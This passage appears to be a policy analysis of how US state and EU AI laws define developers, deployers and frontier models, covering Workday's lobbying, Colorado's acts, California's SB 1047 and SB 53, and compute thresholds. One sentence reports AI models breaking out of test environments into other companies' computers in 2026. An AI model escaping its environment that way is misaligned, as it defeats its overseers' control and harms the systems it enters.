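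The broad definitions in section 230 helped companies that came later because they extend an immunity, whereas the broad wording in the video law extends a duty that private lawyers can enforce for a fixed sum, and no agency can adjust it. The companies that now object had no reason to lobby in 1988, since hardly any of them were in the video business. Even a complete victory for Paramount would not settle what "similar audio visual materials" means, because on appeal the company did not dispute that it is a video tape service provider.

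## "Developer" and "deployer" in state AI laws

The video privacy law puts its main duty on one party, the provider. State laws on automated decisions usually divide responsibility between a developer, which builds a system, and a deployer, which uses it to make decisions about people. If an employer buys software that ranks job applicants, the software company is the developer and the employer is the deployer. (The term "frontier developer", used in laws on the most powerful AI models, has a different meaning.) Software companies campaigned for the division between developers and deployers. Colorado kept it in 2026 while repealing most of the duties the state had assigned to the two roles in 2024.

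### Who asked for two roles

Workday sells personnel software to more than half of the Fortune 500. Its paper *Towards Trusted Innovation* (2023) argues that a developer knows how a tool works but may not see its customers' data or control how they configure the tool, while a deployer controls how it uses the tool but not the tool's design. The paper concludes that each should have duties that match what it controls. It compares this division to privacy law, which often separates a company that decides how to use personal data from a contractor that processes the data for it. It also links to *AI Developers and Deployers: An Important Distinction*, a paper by BSA, a trade association for business-software companies.

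A year later, Workday made the same case in slides for state legislators. *Workday's Perspective on AI Regulation at the State-Level* (Laufer, 2024) proposed that developers and deployers both assess a tool's risks. Developers would also give information to deployers, and deployers would notify the people affected, so a software company would not have to tell job applicants anything.

The basic argument is sound. An employer can't examine the data a vendor used to train its software, and a vendor may not know that an employer has set the software to reject everyone with a gap in their work history. But the slides' further claim that developers "don't make consequential decisions" is harder to accept. If software ranks 500 applicants and a recruiter reads only the top 20, the ranking has in effect rejected the other 480. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, sued Workday after he was rejected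 for more than 100 jobs he had applied for through its software. Workday says the suit has no merit. In July 2024 a federal judge let it continue on the theory that Workday had acted on the employers' behalf.

The European Union arrived at similar roles separately. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act divided duties between a "provider" and a "user". The final act of 2024 replaced "user" with "deployer", which is harder to confuse with a member of the public. A provider develops an AI system, or has somebody else develop it, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name or trademark. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, nonprofessional purposes.

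Civil-rights groups also use the two roles. The AI Civil Rights Act, a 2024 bill in Congress that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) endorsed, assigns duties to developers and deployers. The roles themselves are therefore hard to call industry-favored. The bigger dispute was over which tools the state laws would cover.

### The "controlling factor"

In March 2024, the news site The Record published *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI*, an investigation of a confidential model bill that Workday had been circulating as a template for legislators to adapt. The investigation found language close to the model bill's central elements in bills in California, Connecticut, Illinois, New York, Rhode Island and Washington. Workday said it had not lobbied on AI in Illinois or Rhode Island. Connecticut state senator James Maroney said Workday had sent him the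 model bill and that he had considered its ideas. Maroney also ran a working group of legislators from many states, where a Workday executive presented the company's plan.

The most criticized clause limited coverage to tools that a company had developed and marketed, or "specifically modified", to be "the controlling factor" in a consequential decision, such as one about a job or a loan.

If a recruiter approves each of the software's rejections after a few seconds, the employer can say that the recruiter, not the software, is in control. The bills required no independent audit, so outsiders could not easily check that claim. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, called the clause "a loophole that swallows the entire law". Hayley Tsukayama of EFF added that an employer who claimed the exemption would not have to tell workers that the tool existed. The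 ACLU's Cody Venzke objected that the bills gave workers no right to sue.

Workday replied that the law should distinguish decisions that AI controls from those in which an informed person uses AI's suggestions, stays in charge and is accountable for the result. In its 2023 paper, the company explained that a fully automated tool can make many more decisions, much faster, without human judgment. Workday preferred impact assessments, in which a company writes up a tool's risks itself, over audits, and argued in the paper that auditors did not yet have agreed standards.

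The distinction is reasonable, but the clause did not require an informed person's involvement. It depended on what the tool was for, so a developer could avoid being covered by the law by selling its software as an aid to recruiters. Carmakers have a similar influence over their cars' SAE levels.

By the test used for the other laws, "controlling factor" was industry-favored. Workday wanted it, and it would have covered fewer tools than the wording Colorado enacted that May. But Workday may not have invented the phrase, since its 2023 paper praises a California bill, AB 331, for already using it. Workday also helped develop that bill's successor, AB 2930. Pluribus News' *Top tech firm pulls support for Calif. AI bill* reports that the company changed its position from "endorse" to "support if amended" after legislators amended the bill. AB 2930 did not become law.

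### How many bills resembled Workday's

Researchers at the ACLU and Brown University later measured the resemblance in *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit et al., 2025). They collected 1,804 state and federal bills on AI and automated decisions, introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025. Their software split the bills into sentences, ignored any shorter than ten words, and scored how closely each remaining sentence matched those in three model bills. The score depends on how many insertions and deletions would turn one sentence into the other. A bill counted as highly similar to a model if at least ten of the model's sentences scored 80 percent or more.

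| Model bill | Similar bills in 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to mid-April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workday | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The researchers suggest that press coverage and opposition from advocates may have contributed to the fall in the number of bills like Workday's. That is plausible, but nine bills over three years are too few to show much, and the count for 2025 is incomplete. It is also unclear who copied whom. Three of the similar bills date from 2023, before The Record made Workday's model public, and Pham and colleagues note that those bills could have influenced Workday's draft.

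Connecticut's bill fell below the similarity threshold, although The Record had found key language in it that matched Workday's almost word for word. Both findings could be right, because the study used only the latest version of each bill, and Maroney was still revising his when The Record spoke to him. The test measures how much text two bills share, so a bill could also copy the "controlling factor" clause, change everything else and fall below the threshold.

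The two roles spread much further than Workday's sentences did. When the software sorted the bills into 12 topics by vocabulary, "deployer" and "developer" were among the six most characteristic words of one topic.

### Colorado's first act

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that make a consequential decision or are a "substantial factor" in making one. Consequential decisions included those about jobs, loans, housing, insurance and health care. Governor Jared Polis signed the bill in May 2024 but asked legislators to reduce its burdens. The legislature later postponed its start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026.

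The law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* recounts that several competing bills to amend the 2024 act failed. In October 2025 Governor Polis set up a working group, which published a proposal in March 2026, and the legislature adopted it almost verbatim. Meanwhile xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the 2024 act, and the state's attorney general agreed not to enforce it for the time being. Polis signed the replacement on May 14, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), so the 2024 act never took effect.

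The new act is due to apply from January 1, 2027. The court order that paused enforcement also covers the new act, until two weeks after the judge rules on a request from xAI to block it. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that the pause was still in force in early October.

### From "substantial factor" to "materially influence"

The first act defined "substantial factor" more loosely than the term suggests, requiring only that the system's output assist in a decision and be "capable of altering" the outcome. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* instead covers technology that "materially influences" a decision, which means its output must be more than a trivial factor and actually affect the outcome.

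BSA's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), a markup of the first act, had proposed defining a substantial factor as one that "alters" the outcome, rather than one that could alter it. The legislature used different words with much the same effect, though this does not prove that it was following BSA.

The labels are a poor guide to how strict these tests are. MultiState's *AI Policy Defined* (2025), a lobbying firm's survey of state bills, describes "materially influence" in a Massachusetts bill as a lower threshold than "substantial factor". In Colorado, "materially influence" became the higher threshold because the legislature defined it more narrowly.

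The 2026 act also strengthened some exclusions. The 2024 act excluded listed technologies, such as calculators, databases and spell-checkers, only if they were not a substantial factor in a decision, so the list excluded almost nothing that the act would otherwise have covered. The 2026 act excludes most of the same technologies outright, so a company might now argue that its scoring formula is just a calculator. The legislature guarded against this for spreadsheets, which lose the exclusion if they use machine learning.

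Another carve-out covers AI that only summarizes or organizes information for a person to review, without producing a score, recommendation or similar inference that influences the decision. A résumé summary can still hurt an applicant by leaving out their best job. Anyone relying on the carve-out would have to argue that choosing what to include was not a judgment about the applicant.

### Two roles, fewer duties

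The definition of a deployer hardly changed, although the duties changed much more. In 2024 a deployer was a person doing business in the state "that deploys a high-risk artificial intelligence system". In 2026 "a covered ADMT" (automated decision-making technology) replaced "a high-risk artificial intelligence system".

| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's duties | Take reasonable care to prevent discrimination; document the system and its testing; publish a summary of its systems and how it manages their risks; report discrimination it discovers to the attorney general | Document intended uses, training data and known limits; tell deployers about material updates; keep records |
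| Deployer's duties | Take reasonable care to prevent discrimination; run a risk-management program; assess the system's impact every year; notify people and explain adverse decisions | Notify people; explain adverse outcomes within 30 days; keep records |
| Rights of someone refused a job or loan | Correct wrong data; appeal, with human review if technically feasible | Correct wrong data; human review if commercially reasonable |

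The new act keeps a lighter form of disclosure but drops the duties to look for and prevent discrimination. A deployer of a biased tool can still break ordinary discrimination laws, but somebody now has to notice the bias and bring a case without the yearly assessments that might have revealed it. The act creates no right for individuals to sue, and until 2030 the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action.

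The 2026 act also requires courts hearing discrimination cases under existing state law to divide fault between developers and deployers according to how much each contributed. A developer is liable under this provision only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, marketed or agreed to. Suppose a vendor sells software for scheduling interviews, and an employer uses its response-time data to reject applicants who reply slowly, most of whom turn out to have disabilities. The employer would be responsible for that use, and the vendor probably would not.

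Deployers also gained from the bargain, because neither party can use a contract to shift liability for its own discriminatory acts to the other. Without this rule, a large vendor could require every small employer that bought its software to cover the vendor's liability.

Shook, Hardy & Bacon describes the 2024 rule as joint and several liability, under which an injured person could collect the full amount from either the developer or the deployer. That description seems doubtful, because the 2024 act gave each its own duty of care and left enforcement to the attorney general.

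BSA's markup would also have narrowed "developer" to companies that design a system "specifically intended" for high-risk use, or that modify one in certain ways. The 2026 definition is wider and includes companies that sell a covered system or make components for one. But a developer must provide documentation only for uses it marketed, configured or contracted for, so a software company gets much of the protection BSA wanted without the narrower definition.

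The roles seem to have survived because few people wanted to abolish them, rather than because of lock-in. Vendors, their customers and civil-rights groups all used them, and they match the way companies buy software. The duties, by contrast, had determined opponents and lasted two years without ever applying to anybody. Some companies had probably prepared for the 2024 act, but that would have been at least as good a reason to keep its duties as to keep the roles.

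### Who decides what "materially influence" means

The 2026 act explicitly authorizes the attorney general to update the meaning of its most contested phrase, including by setting presumptions and giving examples. The FCC had no such explicit authority over "information service".

In August 2026 the attorney general's office asked for comments on a low and a high threshold for when a factor is more than trivial, according to the Taiwanese news report *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026). The next draft, in October, kept an earlier presumption that an output materially influenced a decision if it concerned the applicant, the decision-maker reviewed it, and the decision was consistent with it. A deployer could rebut this presumption with evidence that its reviewer had independently examined substantial information.

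This partly answers the critics of "controlling factor", because an employer would need evidence that a person was in charge and could no longer escape the law just by asserting it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objected to the presumption. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argues that it confuses correlation with causation, since a trained reviewer may reach the same conclusion as an accurate tool for independent reasons. He adds that the presumption discourages companies from using human reviewers at all.

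The first point is correct, but a presumption that a deployer can rebut is a sensible response. The deployer, unlike a rejected applicant, knows how long its reviewers spend on each file and how often they disagree with the software. The second point is weaker, because a company without a human reviewer would be covered anyway. EPIC, a privacy group, joined two consumer organizations in asking for stronger rules.

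### Narrower tests in other states

California's new rules on automated decisions, which also apply from January 1, 2027, come closer to what Workday asked for in 2023. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that the rules cover a tool only if a business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, however, a reviewer must understand the output, analyze it along with any other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. A recruiter who approves each rejection in a few seconds would probably not qualify, so California's version closes part of the loophole that critics saw in Workday's.

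Texas passed its law in 2025. The original bill would have regulated developers, deployers and "distributors" that sell AI systems. The enacted version dropped distributors and most of the duties proposed for the private sector. It mainly bans developing or deploying AI for certain harmful purposes, such as intentional discrimination, and a harmful effect on a protected group does not by itself prove intent. An employer that uses AI can therefore be a "deployer" under both the Texas and Colorado laws but have far fewer duties in Texas.

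Virginia legislators considered a third role, the "integrator", for companies that build another company's AI into their own products. MultiState gives the example of a personnel-software company that adds another firm's résumé-scoring model to its program. Legislators removed the term before passing the bill, which the governor vetoed. As companies build more of their tools from other companies' models, states that define only two roles have to classify these intermediaries as either developers or deployers. That choice matters more because some federal AI bills would leave rules on deployers to the states.

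### A lender that modifies a model

Suppose a Colorado lender buys a general-purpose language model and fine-tunes it (trains it further) on 50,000 past loan files. The lender then runs the model as an agent, software that carries out multi-step tasks by itself. The agent asks applicants for documents, checks them, and approves or refuses each loan.

The lender is a deployer under the 2026 act, but not a developer unless it lets another company, such as a credit union, use the agent too. The definition of developer includes anyone who deliberately modifies a technology so that it becomes a covered one, but it excludes a company that develops and uses a system for internal purposes and doesn't make it available to anyone else for consequential decisions.

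The model's seller is probably not a developer either if it never offered the model for lending. The act excludes an earlier developer when an unaffiliated customer changes a system's intended or contracted use by modifying it. If the seller had advertised the model for loan decisions, the fine-tuning would not have changed its intended use, and the seller would be the developer. So the seller's marketing and contracts can determine whether the loan agent has any developer.

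The EU answers this differently because it regulates models and systems separately. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10^24 arithmetic operations, the lender would have to use more than 10^24. Fine-tuning on 50,000 files would take a tiny fraction of that, so the seller remains the model's provider.

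But the lender has also built a system that decides on loans and put it into service under its own name. The EU act treats assessing a person's creditworthiness as a high-risk use. If the lender did this in Europe, it would be both the provider and the deployer of the system, with no exclusion for systems it built for itself.

| Law | The lender | The seller of the general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
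| Colorado, 2024 | Developer and deployer | Developer, but with few duties unless its own system was high-risk |
| Colorado, 2026 | Deployer | Probably neither |
| EU AI Act | Provider and deployer of the loan system | Provider of the model |

Colorado's new act still requires the lender to explain a refusal to the applicant. The lender can do so in the notice that federal credit law already requires, if that notice contains everything the state act requires. But the lender must pass on details about the system and its data only to the extent that it receives them from a developer. If there is no developer, nobody has to give the lender those details or warn it when the seller updates the model, so the lender would have to ask for both in its purchase contract.

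## "Frontier model" in the laws of California, New York and Illinois

Colorado's law covers AI systems based on the decisions they influence, but the first state laws on the most powerful AI models cover them based on how much computation went into training, whatever people later use the models for. California, New York and Illinois all define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. That number entered American law in 2023 as a stopgap, and legislators have kept it while changing almost all the provisions around it.

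### A stopgap from the White House

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on "dual-use foundation models". Its main definition covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. A company could hardly know before training whether its model would fit that description, so the order told the Commerce Department to set technical conditions for reporting and keep them up to date.

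Until the department did so, a simpler test covered any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes this test as a placeholder and explains that such tests are appealing because a company can estimate its training computation in advance, outsiders can check it, and more computation has tended to produce more capable models. But computation is only a proxy for capability, which is only a proxy for risk, so the threshold can stop matching the risk it was meant to track.

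Commerce proposed a reporting rule in September 2024, again using 10^26, but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. No agency replaced the placeholder threshold. Before the revocation, California legislators had borrowed the 10^26 threshold but left out the lower one for biological models.

### How "or" became "and"

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have required developers of "covered models" to take precautions against catastrophic harm, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. The version that the California Senate passed in May 2024 covered a model if it met either of two tests:

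1. Its training used more than 10^26 operations.
2. Its training used enough computation that one could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a 10^26 model from 2024, judged by common benchmarks.

The bill included the second test because better training methods might let a later model match the 2024 ones with much less computation. Critics argued that the bill would stifle innovation, and the Assembly amended it repeatedly. The final version dropped the performance test and added a minimum training cost. A model now had to both use more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, at market prices for cloud computing "as reasonably assessed by the developer".

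The change made no difference in the short term, because anyone who used that much computation in 2024 would have spent more than $100 million, but it would have mattered later. Suppose three companies train models in 2029 and the state has not changed the 10^26 figure.

| Model trained in 2029 | May 2024 version ("or") | Final version ("and") |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^25 operations, $10 million, as capable as a 10^26 model from 2024 | Covered | Not covered |
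| 2 × 10^26 operations, $60 million | Covered | Not covered |
| 2 × 10^27 operations, $500 million | Covered | Covered |

The critics' objection to the performance test had merit. The test compared every future model with those of 2024, so as training became cheaper, it would eventually have covered startups and university laboratories whose models were far from the most advanced. Developers would also have had to predict benchmark scores before training. But legislators could have kept the test and let an agency raise the level each year, whereas the cost floor exempted any model that was cheap to train, however dangerous it was.

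According to LegiPlex, the final bill would have had the state's Government Operations Agency update the definition of a covered model by regulation every year. The agency could have changed the computation figures, but only a new statute could have changed the $100 million figure.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, writing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. The cost floor, added to satisfy critics, had made the bill more vulnerable to that objection.

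### What SB 53 kept and what it lost

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to study the problem. In their June 2025 report, they warned against thresholds based on the developer's size, since a small company can build a risky model and a huge company may only be experimenting with AI. They also advised lawmakers to provide ways to change both the threshold numbers and what is measured. In an earlier draft, quoted in BCLP's *From Veto to Victory*, they said thresholds should be "readily updated to avoid ossification".

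Wiener's next bill, SB 53, dropped most of SB 1047's precautions and focused on disclosure. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed it twice. The July analysis, *SB 53* (2025), describes the bill as covering anyone who had trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. The committee proposed adding a second condition, annual revenue of at least $100 million, to avoid overburdening startups. It also proposed yearly independent audits starting in 2030.

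By September the bill was considerably weaker. The committee's second analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), lists the changes that legislators had made "to address opposition concerns". Among them:

- The revenue line for a large developer rose from $100 million to $500 million.
- The independent audits went.
- The Attorney General lost the power to adjust the definition of a covered developer.
- The duties no longer extended to a covered company's models below 10^26 operations.
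- Companies could send confidential summaries of the risks from models they used internally, instead of publishing their assessments.
- The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- Contractors lost whistleblower protection, and cities lost the power to regulate frontier models.

*California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) likewise reports that legislators weakened the bill after the technology industry lobbied them. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025.

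Some changes went the other way. The bill had defined a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 100 people, or do $1 billion of damage, and the final text lowered the first figure to 50. Legislators also created two tiers. A "frontier developer" is anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model above 10^26 operations, and a "large frontier developer" also has revenue above $500 million, counting its affiliates. The effect of the new revenue line therefore depends on the company. Each of these has trained a frontier model:

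| Annual revenue | Committee's version, July 2025 | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | No duties | Light duties |
| $300 million | Full duties | Light duties |
| $2 billion | Full duties, with audits from 2030 | Full duties, without audits |

A company with light duties must publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date and intended uses, and report serious incidents to the state. A large frontier developer must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and summarize its risk assessments. As the committee describes it, the penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, so the state has fewer ways to enforce the light duties.

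Under the revenue test, a startup that raised $5 billion from investors, spent it on training and sold nothing would not be "large". In 2025, though, probably few companies that trained models with more than 10^26 operations had less than $500 million in revenue. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that the law covers five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

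According to the California Department of Technology, the law's total of computing operations includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material changes by the developer. A company that trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and then refines it with another 3 × 10^25 therefore has a frontier model. But a company that refines someone else's model is a frontier developer only if it uses more than 10^26 operations itself. SB 1047 had set a lower threshold for such companies, at 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million.

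One of the less noticed cuts narrowed the bill's definition of a reportable incident, and it looked like a mistake within a year. In July 2025, the bill would have made companies report any theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) and any loss of control that damaged property. By September, companies had to report either one only if it caused death or injury. In 2026, AI models broke out of test environments and into other companies' computers, apparently without physically hurting anyone. That September, California Governor Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) asked for advice on widening the definition to cover such incidents.

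### A recommendation in place of a power

The July text would have let the Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation each year from 2027. But if the Attorney General concluded that poorer companies, or ones well behind the leaders, also posed a catastrophic risk, the office could only have sent the legislature a proposal. The enacted law lets the state's Department of Technology recommend changes to all three definitions, but not make them.

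| Text | Who updates | What they may change | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2023 | Commerce Department | Any of the technical conditions for reporting | Yes |
| SB 1047, final version | Government Operations Agency | The computation figures | Yes |
| SB 53, July 2025 | Attorney General | Who is a "large developer", within limits | Yes |
| SB 53, as enacted | Department of Technology | All three definitions, including what they measure | No |

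The department has the widest remit of the three state bodies but the least authority. According to the committee, the department may propose replacing the computation and revenue criteria with tests of what a model can do. The experts wanted this flexibility, but any change requires a bill, which opponents can block.

Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the department to prefer definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let a company know before training whether the law will apply. These criteria favor a computation threshold, because nobody can measure a model's abilities before it is trained.

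The department must also "align with a definition adopted in a federal law or regulation", as far as the California act's purposes allow. The July bill would only have required the Attorney General to consider federal and international thresholds. If Congress adopted a narrower definition, the department might have to recommend it to the legislature, although it could argue that a very narrow one would defeat the act's purposes. A company that wants to change California's definition therefore has a reason to lobby in Washington.

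The first recommendation is due on January 1, 2027. The department took public comments until June 1, 2026, but had not published a recommendation by early December. The state's register of agency reports listed deadlines for every year through 2039 under *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, but showed no filing as of August.

The Governor of California (2025) presented this arrangement as a strength, listing it under "Responsiveness" when announcing the law. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) says that the law is "designed to evolve". Orrick worries that as computation gets cheaper, more companies will cross a fixed threshold and the law will cover too many of them. The law may also cover too few as training becomes more efficient. Legislators recognized this second problem in the act's findings, which say that models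 from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

### New York and Illinois follow

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on June 12, 2025, according to Covington & Burling. Like the final SB 1047, the bill set a threshold of 10^26 operations with a $100 million cost floor, and it had no revenue test. It also covered a model distilled from a frontier model, meaning trained on its outputs, if the new model cost more than $5 million. This clause covered some strong models that the cost floor would have excluded, because distillation is a common way to get strong performance cheaply.

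The 2025 bill was stricter than California's law in other ways. It gave companies 72 hours to report an incident, compared with the usual 15 days in California, and allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. But it had no procedure for reviewing the definitions.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, after legislators agreed to amend it. The March 2026 amendment adopted California's definitions, including the $500 million threshold. Those definitions have no distillation clause, so an $8 million model distilled from a frontier model would now normally fall outside the law. New York kept the 72-hour deadline but cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million.

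Illinois adopted the same two thresholds in SB 315 in July 2026. It also required independent audits, which California had removed from SB 53 ten months earlier. Illinois legislators could therefore use California's definition of whom to regulate and still impose stricter requirements.

A company can work out once whether all three laws cover it, which makes compliance simpler. But if California now lowered its revenue threshold to $100 million, companies could object that this would create a patchwork of state rules, an objection they could not make when California chose $500 million. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects California's early choices, including which companies to cover, to shape how the state manages AI risks "for years to come".

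### Which companies backed which law

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. Anthropic first asked for amendments. After legislators made many of them, the company told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, supported the bill.

Anthropic was the only leading AI developer on the Assembly committee's list of SB 53's supporters. It wrote that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many competitors already followed and stop companies from abandoning them under competitive pressure. It also approved of the exemptions for smaller companies. Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements* reports that OpenAI and Meta lobbied against the bill.

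The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, the Chamber of Progress and the Consumer Technology Association opposed SB 53 outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless legislators made further changes. Those three objected to having any revenue threshold, rather than asking for a higher one, and argued that the bill should focus on "model risk, not developer size". They cited DeepSeek, a small Chinese company with an influential model, as an example.

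The DeepSeek example supports the groups' argument less than it seems to, because the company's V3 model took roughly 3 × 10^24 operations to train, about a thirtieth of the law's computation threshold. Removing the revenue requirement would not have brought it under the law. Regulating it would have required a much lower computation threshold or a test of capability, like the one the Assembly had removed from SB 1047. Still, the groups were right that revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is, and the governor's experts had said much the same.

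OpenAI and Anthropic spoke in favor of New York's law after Hochul signed it, while also calling for a federal law. But a political group whose funders included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, campaigned against Alex Bores, the Assembly member who had sponsored the bill.

### Did industry get the wording it wanted?

There is good evidence that companies shaped these laws. The Assembly committee attributed the cuts to the opposition, which is more direct evidence than most of what exists for older statutes. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares bills through June 2026, finds that the strictest state proposals failed while modest ones that "mirror industrial practice" became law. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum penalty for a violation is 0.2 percent of that revenue.

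Yet the definition mostly covers the companies with the most lobbyists. OpenAI, Google and Meta all have far more than $500 million in revenue, so raising the threshold from $100 million to that level did not exempt them. Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* describes the bill as a transparency requirement for "the largest AI companies". If those companies had controlled the definition, they would presumably have extended it to some of their competitors, as the trade groups asked.

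Some parts of the definition favor industry more clearly than others. The 10^26 figure came from the White House, and there is no evidence that a company obtained it. The $500 million line favors mid-sized developers by narrowing their duties, but the trade groups representing larger companies disliked it. The clearest industry-favored change concerns the Attorney General's power to update the definition. Legislators removed that power from the bill to satisfy opponents, which benefits any company that a wider definition might have covered. The largest companies gained most from changes outside the definition, such as the removal of audits and the smaller penalty.

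Anthropic's support fits either interpretation. A law that requires what a company already does demands little change from that company and may burden competitors that do less. But the public also benefits if competitors can no longer quietly drop their safety practices, and Anthropic accepted legal penalties for breaking promises it was previously free to abandon.

### California reconsiders

California began to revisit the compromise before the law was a year old. In September 2026, Newsom signed an act creating a system for certifying independent organizations that assess AI models. In an executive order the same month, he asked for advice on requiring every large frontier developer to host such organizations in its laboratories. He also asked about a "kill switch", which resembles the shutdown requirement in the bill he had vetoed.

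The Government Operations Agency answered in November with a report recommending state safety standards, mandatory outside testing and power to order an emergency shutdown, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The report is separate from the Department of Technology's yearly recommendation, but it also concerns the definitions. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI audits, welcomed a proposal to classify companies that spend heavily on AI research as large frontier developers "regardless of their revenue", which would cover the startup with $5 billion and no sales. The Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026) includes AVERI's comments and a promise from Governor-elect Xavier Becerra to move quickly on new legislation.

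The Assure Act, a California bill, followed in December. Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, reports that it would also extend the state's AI rules to more companies and to more of the model development process.

This is poor evidence for lock-in so far, since the state is reconsidering the revenue threshold and the lack of audits after little more than a year. But Newsom's order used the term "large frontier developer" to specify which companies should host the inspectors. If legislators attach inspections and shutdown orders to that term, a company near the threshold will have a much stronger reason to avoid crossing it than it did when the main duty was to publish a document.

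## Who may change the frontier threshold: federal bills and the EU AI Act

Several federal bills on advanced AI use the same threshold as the three state laws, 10^26 operations, which began as a White House placeholder. The threshold in the European Union's AI Act is ten times lower. The bills and the EU act differ more over who may change the threshold, and in which direction. Legislators need to decide this because a fixed threshold gradually comes to cover the wrong models.

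### How a compute threshold ages

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses more than 200 test results for models from 2012 to 2023. It estimates that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. The table applies those rates to a hypothetical ability that took 10^26 operations at the end of 2023.

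| Computation needed halves every | Fall per year | Needed at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 8 months | 2.8-fold | 4.4 × 10^24 |
| 5 months | 5.3-fold | 6.8 × 10^23 |

At the middle rate, a company could now reproduce the ability with less than a twentieth of the computation, and the model would fall below both the American and the European thresholds. But the estimate is based on how well models predicted text, not on whether they could help somebody make a weapon, and its data end in 2023.

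A company can reduce its training computation further by starting from a model that another company has already trained. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek further trained a 32-billion-parameter model released by Alibaba, using about 800,000 examples produced with DeepSeek's own, much larger models. The result beat OpenAI's o1-mini, then four months old, on several benchmarks. The usual rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter per token (a word or piece of a word). Alibaba had used about 18 trillion tokens, so its training took roughly 3.5 × 10^24 operations. DeepSeek's further training probably took well under 1 percent of that.

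Training is also only part of the computation that makes a system capable. A model can attempt a problem a hundred times and keep the answer that passes a check, or several models can work together through other software. The abilities and risks of AI systems increasingly depend on this surrounding software and on the computing power used to run them (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), but a training threshold counts neither.

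Cheaper computation makes the threshold outdated in the opposite direction, by letting more models cross it, as Orrick warned about California's threshold. The research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 operations by June 2025. It projected about 10 models above 10^26 by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of those later models will presumably come from companies well behind the leaders.

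Whether to raise or lower the threshold therefore depends on which risks concern legislators most. If they are worried about a particular ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, the threshold should fall as that ability takes less computation to produce. It should rise as leading developers use more computation if the main concern is unforeseen risks from the most advanced models.

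### A power that only goes up

The FRONTIER Act seems to reflect both fears. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it as H.R. 9925 on July 23, 2026, with cosponsors including the Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Under section 3(f) of the July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), this official "may by regulation increase" the computation threshold and some revenue and spending thresholds, but the section gives no power to lower them.

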